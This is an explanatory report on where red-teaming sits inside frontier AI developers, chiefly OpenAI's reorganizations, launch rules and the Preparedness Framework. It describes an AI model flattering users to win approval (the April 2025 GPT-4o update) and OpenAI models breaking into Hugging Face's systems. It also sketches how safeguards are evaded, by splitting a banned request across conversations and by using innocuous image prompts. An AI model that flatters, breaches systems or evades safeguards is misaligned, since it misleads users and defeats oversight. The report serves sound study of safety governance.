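# Which organizational unit owns red-teaming inside frontier AI developers

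## What red-teaming is, who can own it and what power a finding can have

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking or misusing an AI model or product to find harmful abilities and failures before other people do. It is routine at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft and Meta. Each of these companies pays people to red-team its own models. The testers' reporting line, which is the chain of managers above them up to the chief executive or the board, affects what they look for, how early they see a new model, and whether anyone has to listen when they find something.

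### Three jobs under one name

The term comes from the military, where a red team played the enemy, and cybersecurity specialists later adopted it for staff who break into their own employer's systems. AI companies broadened it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded, defines red-teaming in *What is red teaming?* as a structured process for finding "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats", which covers three rather different jobs.

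One kind of red-teaming tests for dangerous abilities, meaning what the model could do without safeguards for someone with bad intentions. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours on this question. The company taught them to jailbreak the model (get round its trained refusals) and gave them an interface without the monitoring that runs on its public products. A single alarming answer proves little, because a model adds to the danger only if it gives precise and reliable help across many steps of a task.

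Testing whether safeguards hold is a different exercise, in which testers leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. Safeguards are the measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Testers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures, which the filters should have stopped, by describing innocent objects that look like something else. OpenAI strengthened the filters before it released the system.

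The remaining job is to attack the product and its infrastructure as a hacker would, by stealing the model, tampering with its training data, or hiding instructions in a web page that the model will later read. Some specialists would use "red teaming" only for this work. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 conference talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, red-team leads at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, reserved the term for end-to-end simulations with a defined attacker, goal and set of capabilities. It called prompting a model for toxic or biased text "adversarial testing". *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports a similar complaint from practitioners with experience in other fields, who felt that the new usage discarded what those fields had learned. Microsoft uses the term for work on both security flaws and harmful content. This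 broader usage now prevails, at least in company documents, so a team's title is a poor guide to its work.

### One finding, from tester to release

A finding is anything a red team reports, such as a harmful ability, a failed safeguard or an unexpected behaviour. An invented example shows the route a finding might take.

A developer plans to release a model in three weeks. A tester trained in virology gets a near-final version with its safeguards on and asks it for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. The model refuses. She then breaks the request into a dozen questions that a student might ask about laboratory technique, puts each in a separate conversation, and gets useful answers to nearly all of them.

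She writes this up. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI commonly asks testers for the prompts, the model's replies, the category of risk, a rating on a scale such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for the rating. She rates this finding high. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so her team lead repeats the attack 50 times, and it works 31 times.

Someone then has to decide what sort of problem this is. If the model knows too much, the report goes to the staff who compare the model with the company's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its published safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a pause. If a filter missed the pattern, the report goes to the engineers who build filters. Three weeks before a launch, the second reading is more comfortable, because a filter takes days to change and a crossed threshold could delay the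 whole release.

The engineers add a filter that works across conversations, and on the retest the attack succeeds 4 times in 50. Six days remain, and a colleague is already drafting the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that the company will publish with the model. The tester has an opinion on whether 4 in 50 is good enough. Whether that opinion counts depends on the launch gate, a step the model must pass before release, and on who decides there.

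### Five places to put a red team

The owner of a red team is the unit that employs the testers, sets their priorities and reports their results. A red team's placement is the kind of department it sits in, which can be safety research, policy, product, trust and safety, or security. One company may have several red teams in different departments, as Google does.

Safety researchers know how models learn and how to draw out abilities that a casual user would never see. They are also the most likely to get early access. The earliest versions, which have no safeguards, show a model's underlying abilities, although Ahmad and colleagues warn that such results can be obsolete by the time the company ships. Researchers gain standing from discovering something new, which suits open-ended searching. But they may share colleagues, and sometimes a boss, with the people who built the model. In *Organization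 Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked close to it. One of them said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to let that knowledge guide their search, and become less inventive.

A policy department deals with governments and outside experts. Its staff are good at recruiting specialists, such as virologists or election experts, and turning their findings into public documents. They want officials to find the company credible, which gives them reason to take grave risks seriously but also to care how the results will read. They normally depend on another department for access to unreleased models and for engineers to fix the problems they find.

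Product teams know how customers behave and can test the product customers will get, including its search tools, memory and filters. But they are also responsible for the launch date, which can put pressure on testing. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said testing began only after the software was built, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders had better win. Another repeated an office joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience and several worked at universities, so the study is better evidence that such pressure exists than of how common it is at a large American developer.

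Trust and safety is the department that writes and enforces the rules on how people may use a company's products. Its staff have seen real abuse at scale, including fraud, harassment and the sexual exploitation of children. They learn mostly from live products and may not see a new model until its launch review begins. They tend to test against written rules, which makes testing consistent but can reduce it to a checklist. One expert in the Chinese study tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand banned terms, which would have missed any harm that no term on the list covered.

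Security teams know how attackers work, have experience with intrusions and get credit for breaking things. They usually also have a system for rating flaws and following up with the engineers who must fix them. They tend to have the most access to systems that are in use or close to it. Brunner and colleagues list machine learning "deployed in production" among the elements of a red team, along with subject expertise and an attacker's mindset. Security teams are weaker at finding harm that involves no attacker, such as a chatbot giving a distressed user terrible advice. They can learn to look for this, and Microsoft already described its testing in 2023 as covering ordinary users as well as malicious ones.

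### Four degrees of authority

Placement does not settle what happens to a finding. Its power over a release comes in four degrees:

1. The finding is filed. Testers record it, and nobody has to act on it before launch.
2. The finding must be considered. Whoever decides on the release has to take it into account, and may then release anyway.
3. The finding blocks release unless a named executive overrules it. Shipping takes a deliberate act by an identifiable person.
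4. The owner can itself stop the release. Executives who want to ship have to persuade the owner.

In the invented case, if the report is only filed, the 4 successes in 50 are just recorded in a database. If the report must be considered, the head of the launch reads the result and then signs off. If the finding blocks release, the model waits until someone such as the chief scientist signs an exception. If the owner can stop the release, the virologist's own department decides whether 4 in 50 is acceptable.

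Filing is enough for many findings, so the interesting cases are the serious ones. As *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out, an organization need not fix every risk its testers identify, and testers of a chatbot can keep producing odd outputs indefinitely.

A red team that can only advise has much less power than one that can veto a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every developer should state publicly who can stop a release, and it does not count the power to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. It also wants companies to record the name of anyone who overrides a warning. It says that a stop authority nobody has ever used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", but it considers the number of stops a bad measure and prefers to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. That seems right, because a red team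 that gets a filter rebuilt two weeks before launch may never need to block anything.

Published policies are often vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Ten got at least half marks for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but the paper still found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. OpenAI, for example, has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's framework lets its leaders decide without the group's participation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group. It also judged it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

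An advisory group of this kind is also separate from the red team. Testers supply the evidence and other people weigh it, so a committee with a veto can exist above a red team whose findings have no formal force.

### The starting point in 2023

In early 2023, temporary groups did much of this work. Although Microsoft had set up a standing AI Red Team in 2018, it still gathered more than 20 specialists from law, policy, engineering, security and other fields to probe GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind its Bing chatbot, and then more than 50 to probe the chatbot itself. OpenAI had recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. DeepMind's researchers had tried automating the work by using one language model to write about 500,000 questions for another, and some of the questions drew offensive replies.

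On July 21, 2023, the US government announced that seven companies, including all five named above, had made voluntary commitments. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team every major new model more powerful than those then on the market, using both their own staff and outsiders. They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. They would publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, and would limit access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to staff whose jobs required it. They also made a general promise of "empowering trust and safety teams".

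Most of the companies already red-teamed internally, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*; the new commitment was that all of them would let outside experts test their systems before release. The companies' promises did not specify which department should own the work or how a bad result should affect a launch. They also did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023).

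Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming in all the promised risk areas. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. OpenAI had the highest overall score but did not earn that point.

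### How outsiders learn who reports to whom

Companies rarely publish organization charts, so outsiders piece the structure together from several kinds of evidence, and each is good for something different.

Company documents, such as safety frameworks, system cards and blog posts, are the best source for official procedure but a much weaker one for practice. Stelling and colleagues caution that a documented commitment may not match what a company does. Wang and colleagues allow that a company may keep a promise without publishing any proof, so the absence of a team or rule from a document is weak evidence that it does not exist. Academic reviews built on these documents have the same limit, including the case studies in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which rest on disclosed details.

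Some of these documents now carry more legal weight than the blog posts of 2023. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires a large developer's framework to cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, though a company can still be vague without saying anything false.

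Surveys fill some gaps. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list their technical safety teams, Anthropic included its Frontier Red Team alongside its alignment and interpretability researchers, while Meta listed a team with preparedness, red-teaming and alignment in its title. These answers show which teams a company regards as safety research, but not whom each team's manager reports to. The institute's index also does not cover Microsoft.

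A job advertisement is decent evidence of where a red team sat in the company on the day the advertisement was posted, because a company has little reason to mislead applicants about the department they would join. But it describes the job the company hopes to fill, and it seldom mentions whether the role carries any power over a launch. Conference talks and staff members' own profiles have similar strengths and go out of date just as fast.

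Outsiders learn about reorganizations and overruled warnings mostly from leaked memos and press reports. An authentic memo is strong evidence of what a leader told the staff, but weaker evidence of the reasons for the decision. Anonymous sources may have witnessed the decision, or may have lost the argument and left, and readers usually cannot tell which. A press report is more credible when several people with separate access agree, or when the company confirms the facts and disputes only their meaning. If the company denies the facts and no document settles the matter, neither account can be ruled out.

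## OpenAI: from policy researchers to the research division

In 2023, policy researchers ran OpenAI's testing by outside experts. By August 2026, the people leading its work on the most severe risks were three levels below the chief research officer, who also oversees model development. OpenAI reorganized many times in between, but it changed its rules on who decides whether to launch a model much less. Those rules limit how much any reorganization could help or hurt a red team.

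### Policy researchers and their outside experts

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, credits Lama Ahmad as lead of the programme that brought in the 41 outsiders who tested the model, and Sandhini Agarwal as one of two leads for the system card. The credits do not mention departments, but *MIT Technology Review* described Agarwal that month as working on policy. Miles Brundage, who had headed the policy research team, listed starting the external red-teaming programme among the team's work when he left in October 2024. Policy Research therefore almost certainly owned the programme, though the evidence is a job description and a departing manager's recollection.

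In September 2023 OpenAI replaced one-off recruiting with the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts it could call on at different stages of a model's development. Some members might give as few as five to ten hours a year. There is less evidence about who ran the network, but it was probably Ahmad and Agarwal, the first two names on the 2024 paper about how OpenAI picks and briefs outside testers.

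### Preparedness and its heads

By December 2023 OpenAI had replaced its trust-and-safety division with three teams, which it distinguished by how far ahead they looked. Safety Systems, under Lilian Weng, dealt with misuse of current products such as ChatGPT. Preparedness, under the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, assessed new frontier models for catastrophic risks. Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on controlling future systems much more capable than people. Under this arrangement, testing whether safeguards hold would fall mainly to Safety Systems, and testing for dangerous abilities mainly to Preparedness.

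OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. It disbanded AGI Readiness in October, when Brundage, who was by then advising the team, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic researchers moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. The external testing programme outlasted the policy team that had started it, since Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues published their account of it in November.

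Preparedness survived, but in July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry from leading it to research on AI reasoning, without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. By April 2025 Candela had also left the post, for what he called an internship on a healthcare team. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, learned this from his LinkedIn page. A spokesperson told the newsletter that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", a staff committee that Agarwal had chaired for two months, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

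Sixteen months after OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, the team behind it had no single head. A former senior employee told Obsolete anonymously that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, losing Mądry did more harm than any reorganization. The public learned of both changes of head only because journalists noticed them.

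### Safety moves under research

OpenAI's research division had some formal responsibility for safety from at least March 24, 2025. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman gave larger roles to three executives, including Mark Chen, the new chief research officer. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* quotes Chen's brief, which was to keep pushing the frontier "in capability and safety", so one executive was now responsible for both, at least on paper.

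Altman still directly oversaw the safety and security teams a year later. In March 2026 he told staff he was giving up that role to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centers, according to The Information. The evidence for who took over the teams is weaker. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an Intelligibberish blog post relaying The Information's report, says safety went to Chen and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. Chen reassigned the safety teams in July, which supports the claim about safety.

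The split matters because some of OpenAI's red-teaming is a security exercise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists red-teaming of the company's corporate, research and product systems among its security controls. If the blog is right about the destinations, testers who attack the models and testers who attack the infrastructure have worked under different executives since March 2026. The two groups would have to coordinate on a problem that involves both, such as a model that can break out of its test environment.

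The July change added a level of management. Chen told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend). Glaese became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily and report to Glaese. Heidecke had held the post for two years, and his work included the preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A critical newsletter post, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, adds that Glaese reports to Chen.

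A memo that a reporter has seen is good evidence for the new reporting line, and OpenAI's statements in August are consistent with it. None of these accounts mentions the staff who run external red-teaming, who probably belong to the safety teams that Chen moved. Agarwal, who worked on GPT-4's system card and later chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

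### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

By this time Preparedness had a head again. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate owners for biological risk and cyber risk. Scandinaro was staying to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, whose title gives the company's reported explanation.

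"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to its article, admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

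Both accounts have specialists leading the work on each kind of danger, which The Next Web treats as undisputed, but they differ on whether those specialists still make up a team. OpenAI's statement mentions nobody between the three leaders and Jain, and Scandinaro's new job covers a narrower subject than his old one. If nothing is missing from this account, Preparedness is now several groups under Jain, and no one below Jain is responsible for assessing all the risks together. Someone at OpenAI could honestly call those groups a team, though a person who had worked under a head of Preparedness could also honestly say the team no longer exists.

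OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document from May 2026, lists a Head of Preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to it. Scandinaro held the job then, but OpenAI's August statement does not make clear whether anyone has held it since. The company had already described much the same way of spreading the work around to Obsolete in April 2025. It then hired a head, and apparently went back to spreading the work around within about six months.

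On the best available evidence, in August 2026 the three specialists reported to Jain, Jain reported to Glaese, and Glaese reported to Chen. OpenAI confirmed the first link, and Chen's memo established the second. The third depends on the newsletter's account and on Chen's evident authority over both Jain and Glaese. Chen presumably reports to Altman.

### How a test result reaches a decision

OpenAI's formal launch process is separate from this management chain. The 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out the process and covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, along with some powerful agents it uses only internally. The framework concerns severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of what a red team finds in a chatbot is far less serious and goes through other channels.

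Testing starts with automated evaluations, whose results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed the High or Critical capability threshold for each tracked danger. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk, for example by letting an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen.

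Red-teaming by human experts is optional at this stage. If the automated results leave the group unsure, it can request "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies, and tests by outside organizations. Automated tests are quicker to repeat on each new model, and OpenAI says it emphasizes them because it now releases models so often. But a virologist who would try something the tests leave out may join the process late, or only if the automated results already look worrying.

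Red-teamers have a more definite role in the next step. If a model reaches High, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, which measures would prevent it and how well those measures work. OpenAI lists expert and automated red-teaming among the ways to test the measures. The invented virologist's finding that her attack still worked 4 times in 50 after a fix would belong in that report.

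The advisory group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes. OpenAI tells it to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still dealing with the risk. The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

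Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms. The framework denies members any ability to "filibuster", so that leadership can decide without the group. As Obsolete noticed when OpenAI published the framework, it does not name the members. Agarwal's first term as chair would have ended in early 2026, and neither framework names a successor.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the leadership. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, with Altman as one of its first members (Fortune, 2024). He was off the committee by September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. A separate board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft reviewed some earlier releases. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety and Security Committee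 can review decisions and demand reports, and OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the directors have to learn of a problem before they can act, and the procedure doesn't automatically send them a red team's findings, even when leadership has overruled the advisory group.

Employees have some protection. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework under a separate policy. A tester can therefore find out whether the group took a warning seriously. That access may matter because a former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so "siloed" that staff could not tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

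### What changed between the frameworks

The 2023 version already had an advisory group, gave leadership the final decision and let the board reverse it. The larger changes were to the risks OpenAI tracks and the test a model must pass. In 2026, OpenAI added a second set of definitions in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

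| | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
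| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower with safeguards in place | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk within acceptable levels |
| Who decides | Leadership; the board can reverse | Leadership; the board can reverse | Refers to the 2025 procedure |

Fortune (2025) described the change in the release condition as a retreat. OpenAI had promised not to release anything above medium risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps. That description is fair, but it makes the old rule sound stricter than it was, because the 2023 rule used the risk score measured with safeguards on. OpenAI has since abandoned that method as flawed, and now measures what a model can do with almost no refusals and assesses each safeguard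 separately.

The new method probably gives a better picture of the danger, but it leaves more to judgment. Under the 2023 rule, a model that scored "high" after safeguards had failed a stated test, and an executive who wanted to ship it would have had to break the rule or change it. Now the same executive could argue that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI dropped other commitments as well. It stopped testing for persuasive ability under the framework and now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that recent models had already reached the medium level in that category. OpenAI also gave safety drills lower priority, in favor of continuous red-teaming. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was broadly pleased with the update but told his followers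 that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He cited an earlier promise to test versions of a model with extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The 2025 text mentions such training only for cases where it matches the access users will get, for instance if OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights.

A further clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Another company's release can therefore weaken the safeguards that a red team's finding would otherwise require.

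The 2023 framework assigned the technical work to the Preparedness team by name. In a change that got little attention, the 2025 version refers only to "our team" and a "safety organization leader" who works with the advisory group. OpenAI could therefore break up Preparedness without changing the procedure. The dispute of August 2026 is about who gathers the evidence and how well they can see all of it, not about authority over launches, which Preparedness never had.

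The Frontier Governance Framework's section on the allocation of responsibility assigns compliance in the United States to OpenAI OpCo LLC, OpenAI's operating company, and compliance in the EU to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risks there. For detail on who decides a launch, it refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue, but not who accepted a risk. The document also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers manipulation again, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor products after release.

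On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced another revision of its safety framework. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its unreleased Astra model had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both called the revision a rewrite, and Constantin added that most of the framework dated from December 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used a milder word, promising to "evolve" the framework so that it would cover training as well as release.

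OpenAI had apparently not published the new Preparedness Framework by late autumn. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 1, still linked to the April 2025 version. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an updated specification of how models should behave and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, the wider scope that OpenAI had promised in August.

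### How much power a finding has

At OpenAI, decision-makers must consider a serious finding but may still release the model, which is the second of the four degrees of authority. Leadership may also act without the advisory group, which weakens this requirement because the procedure then does not guarantee that anyone with the final say has read the evidence.

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold has more force. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI committed in 2025 to halt further development until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. These rules resemble the third degree, where a finding blocks release until an identifiable person overrules it. But the framework identifies an office rather than a person, and the holder of that office also decides whether the safeguards are good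 enough. The virologist's 4 successes in 50 would not block anything by themselves. The advisory group might call for more work on the filter, and the chief executive's designate could accept the remaining risk the same day.

Since August 2026, staff have had a stronger power over training and internal testing. When the monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without first having to persuade an executive, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This comes close to the fourth degree, but it applies to a process that runs on the company's computers and that staff can restart the next day. Leadership still decides on launches, which involve customers and a planned date.

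### For and against integration

In his memo, Chen justified the July reorganization as a way to give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He pointed out that OpenAI was training models faster and had much less time between releases. This is a serious argument when a red team can only advise. A tester who hears about a model's design months ahead can get it changed before anyone has promised it to customers. If the tester first sees it at the launch review, they have to ask for a delay, which leadership can refuse under OpenAI's rules.

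In a largely critical article, The Next Web made a related case for dividing up Preparedness. It argued that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while the people who know the models best work elsewhere. Experts on biological or cyber risk who sit with the engineers can see how the system works and get problems fixed.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, as The Next Web reported in July. Leike told the Financial Times in August that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of shiny products, much as he had when he resigned in 2024. He knows the company well, but he has since worked for its competitor Anthropic, and his complaint is more about priorities than reporting lines. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* makes the structural point better, arguing that where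 the function now sits matters more than how many safety leaders have left. It also points to Chen's remark about faster releases. The memo gives the shorter cycle as a reason to bring safety closer to research, but it could equally be a reason to keep them apart, since the division trying to release faster now controls the safety work that could slow it down.

The record before 2026 does not show that separation worked well. In April 2025, when Safety Systems had its own head and had not yet moved under Glaese, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson suggested to Obsolete that this description was not very fair and said OpenAI's practices remained rigorous. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in August 2026, weeks after the merger, so the new structure has not prevented it from acting on alarming results.

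The critics have a stronger case about what happens when safety and research disagree. While Altman oversaw the safety teams himself, their head could take an objection directly to the person with the final say. Now Glaese or Chen can settle it first, and both are also responsible for research that the company wants to release. The Safety Advisory Group offers a second route to the top, because its recommendations go to leadership regardless of what the managers in between think. But the chief executive can designate someone else to receive them and decide, and the published framework does not identify that person. If it were Chen, both routes would end with him.

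## OpenAI: what testers' findings did to two launches

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had left some of its own testers uneasy, then withdrew it within days. In August 2026 it slowed work on a new model, Astra, because of its test results, and released the model four weeks later. OpenAI has described both decisions at length but rarely says who made them.

### The update that flattered its users

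In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an update had to go through. Automated tests scored the updated model on maths, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff chatted with it at length, which the company informally called a "vibe check". OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings and how they used it.

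Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for deception and hallucination mainly to track its progress. It red-teamed frontier models and risky new kinds of product, but it does not mention red-teaming this update. The staff who noticed something wrong were model designers doing the vibe check. They knew the company's written rules on how its models should behave, and their reports served the same purpose as red-teaming, although they were not red-teamers.

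In OpenAI's account, some testers worried about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had thought this version, which staff called HH, was off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

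Both accounts can be true if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel but put something vaguer in its test results. OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. But the company had a reason to describe the warning as vague, because ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse, and the newspaper had several sources for its version.

Results from the automated tests were generally good, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to come back daily. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance and Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update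 and admitted a week later that this had been wrong.

The A/B test was particularly bad at detecting sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, which had also helped cause the problem. In training the update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy down. Users' approval in the A/B test then made the problem look like an improvement, while a tester who disliked being flattered was better placed to notice it.

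OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback when updating a product that 500 million people used each week. The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

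Nobody has publicly identified who decided to launch, and OpenAI's account uses only "we". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, which suggests that a product executive was in charge of the launch. They do not say that he overruled the testers.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. On paper, the new rule meant decision-makers could no longer consider such findings and launch anyway, but OpenAI did not specify who could invoke the rule or set it aside.

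The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By September 2026 OpenAI was running simulated long conversations to test for emotional reliance, and it reported the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It gave no pass mark for these tests, so outsiders cannot tell what result would stop a launch.

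### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI had a separate reason to worry about Astra within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which the model had no part.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. The evidence at this stage was expert judgment and a few days of internal evaluations, and OpenAI published no scores.

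OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which covered isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the model's weights. Work that met the rules continued, with monitors watching every use of Astra as an agent. It also said it would test its safeguards more heavily and have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

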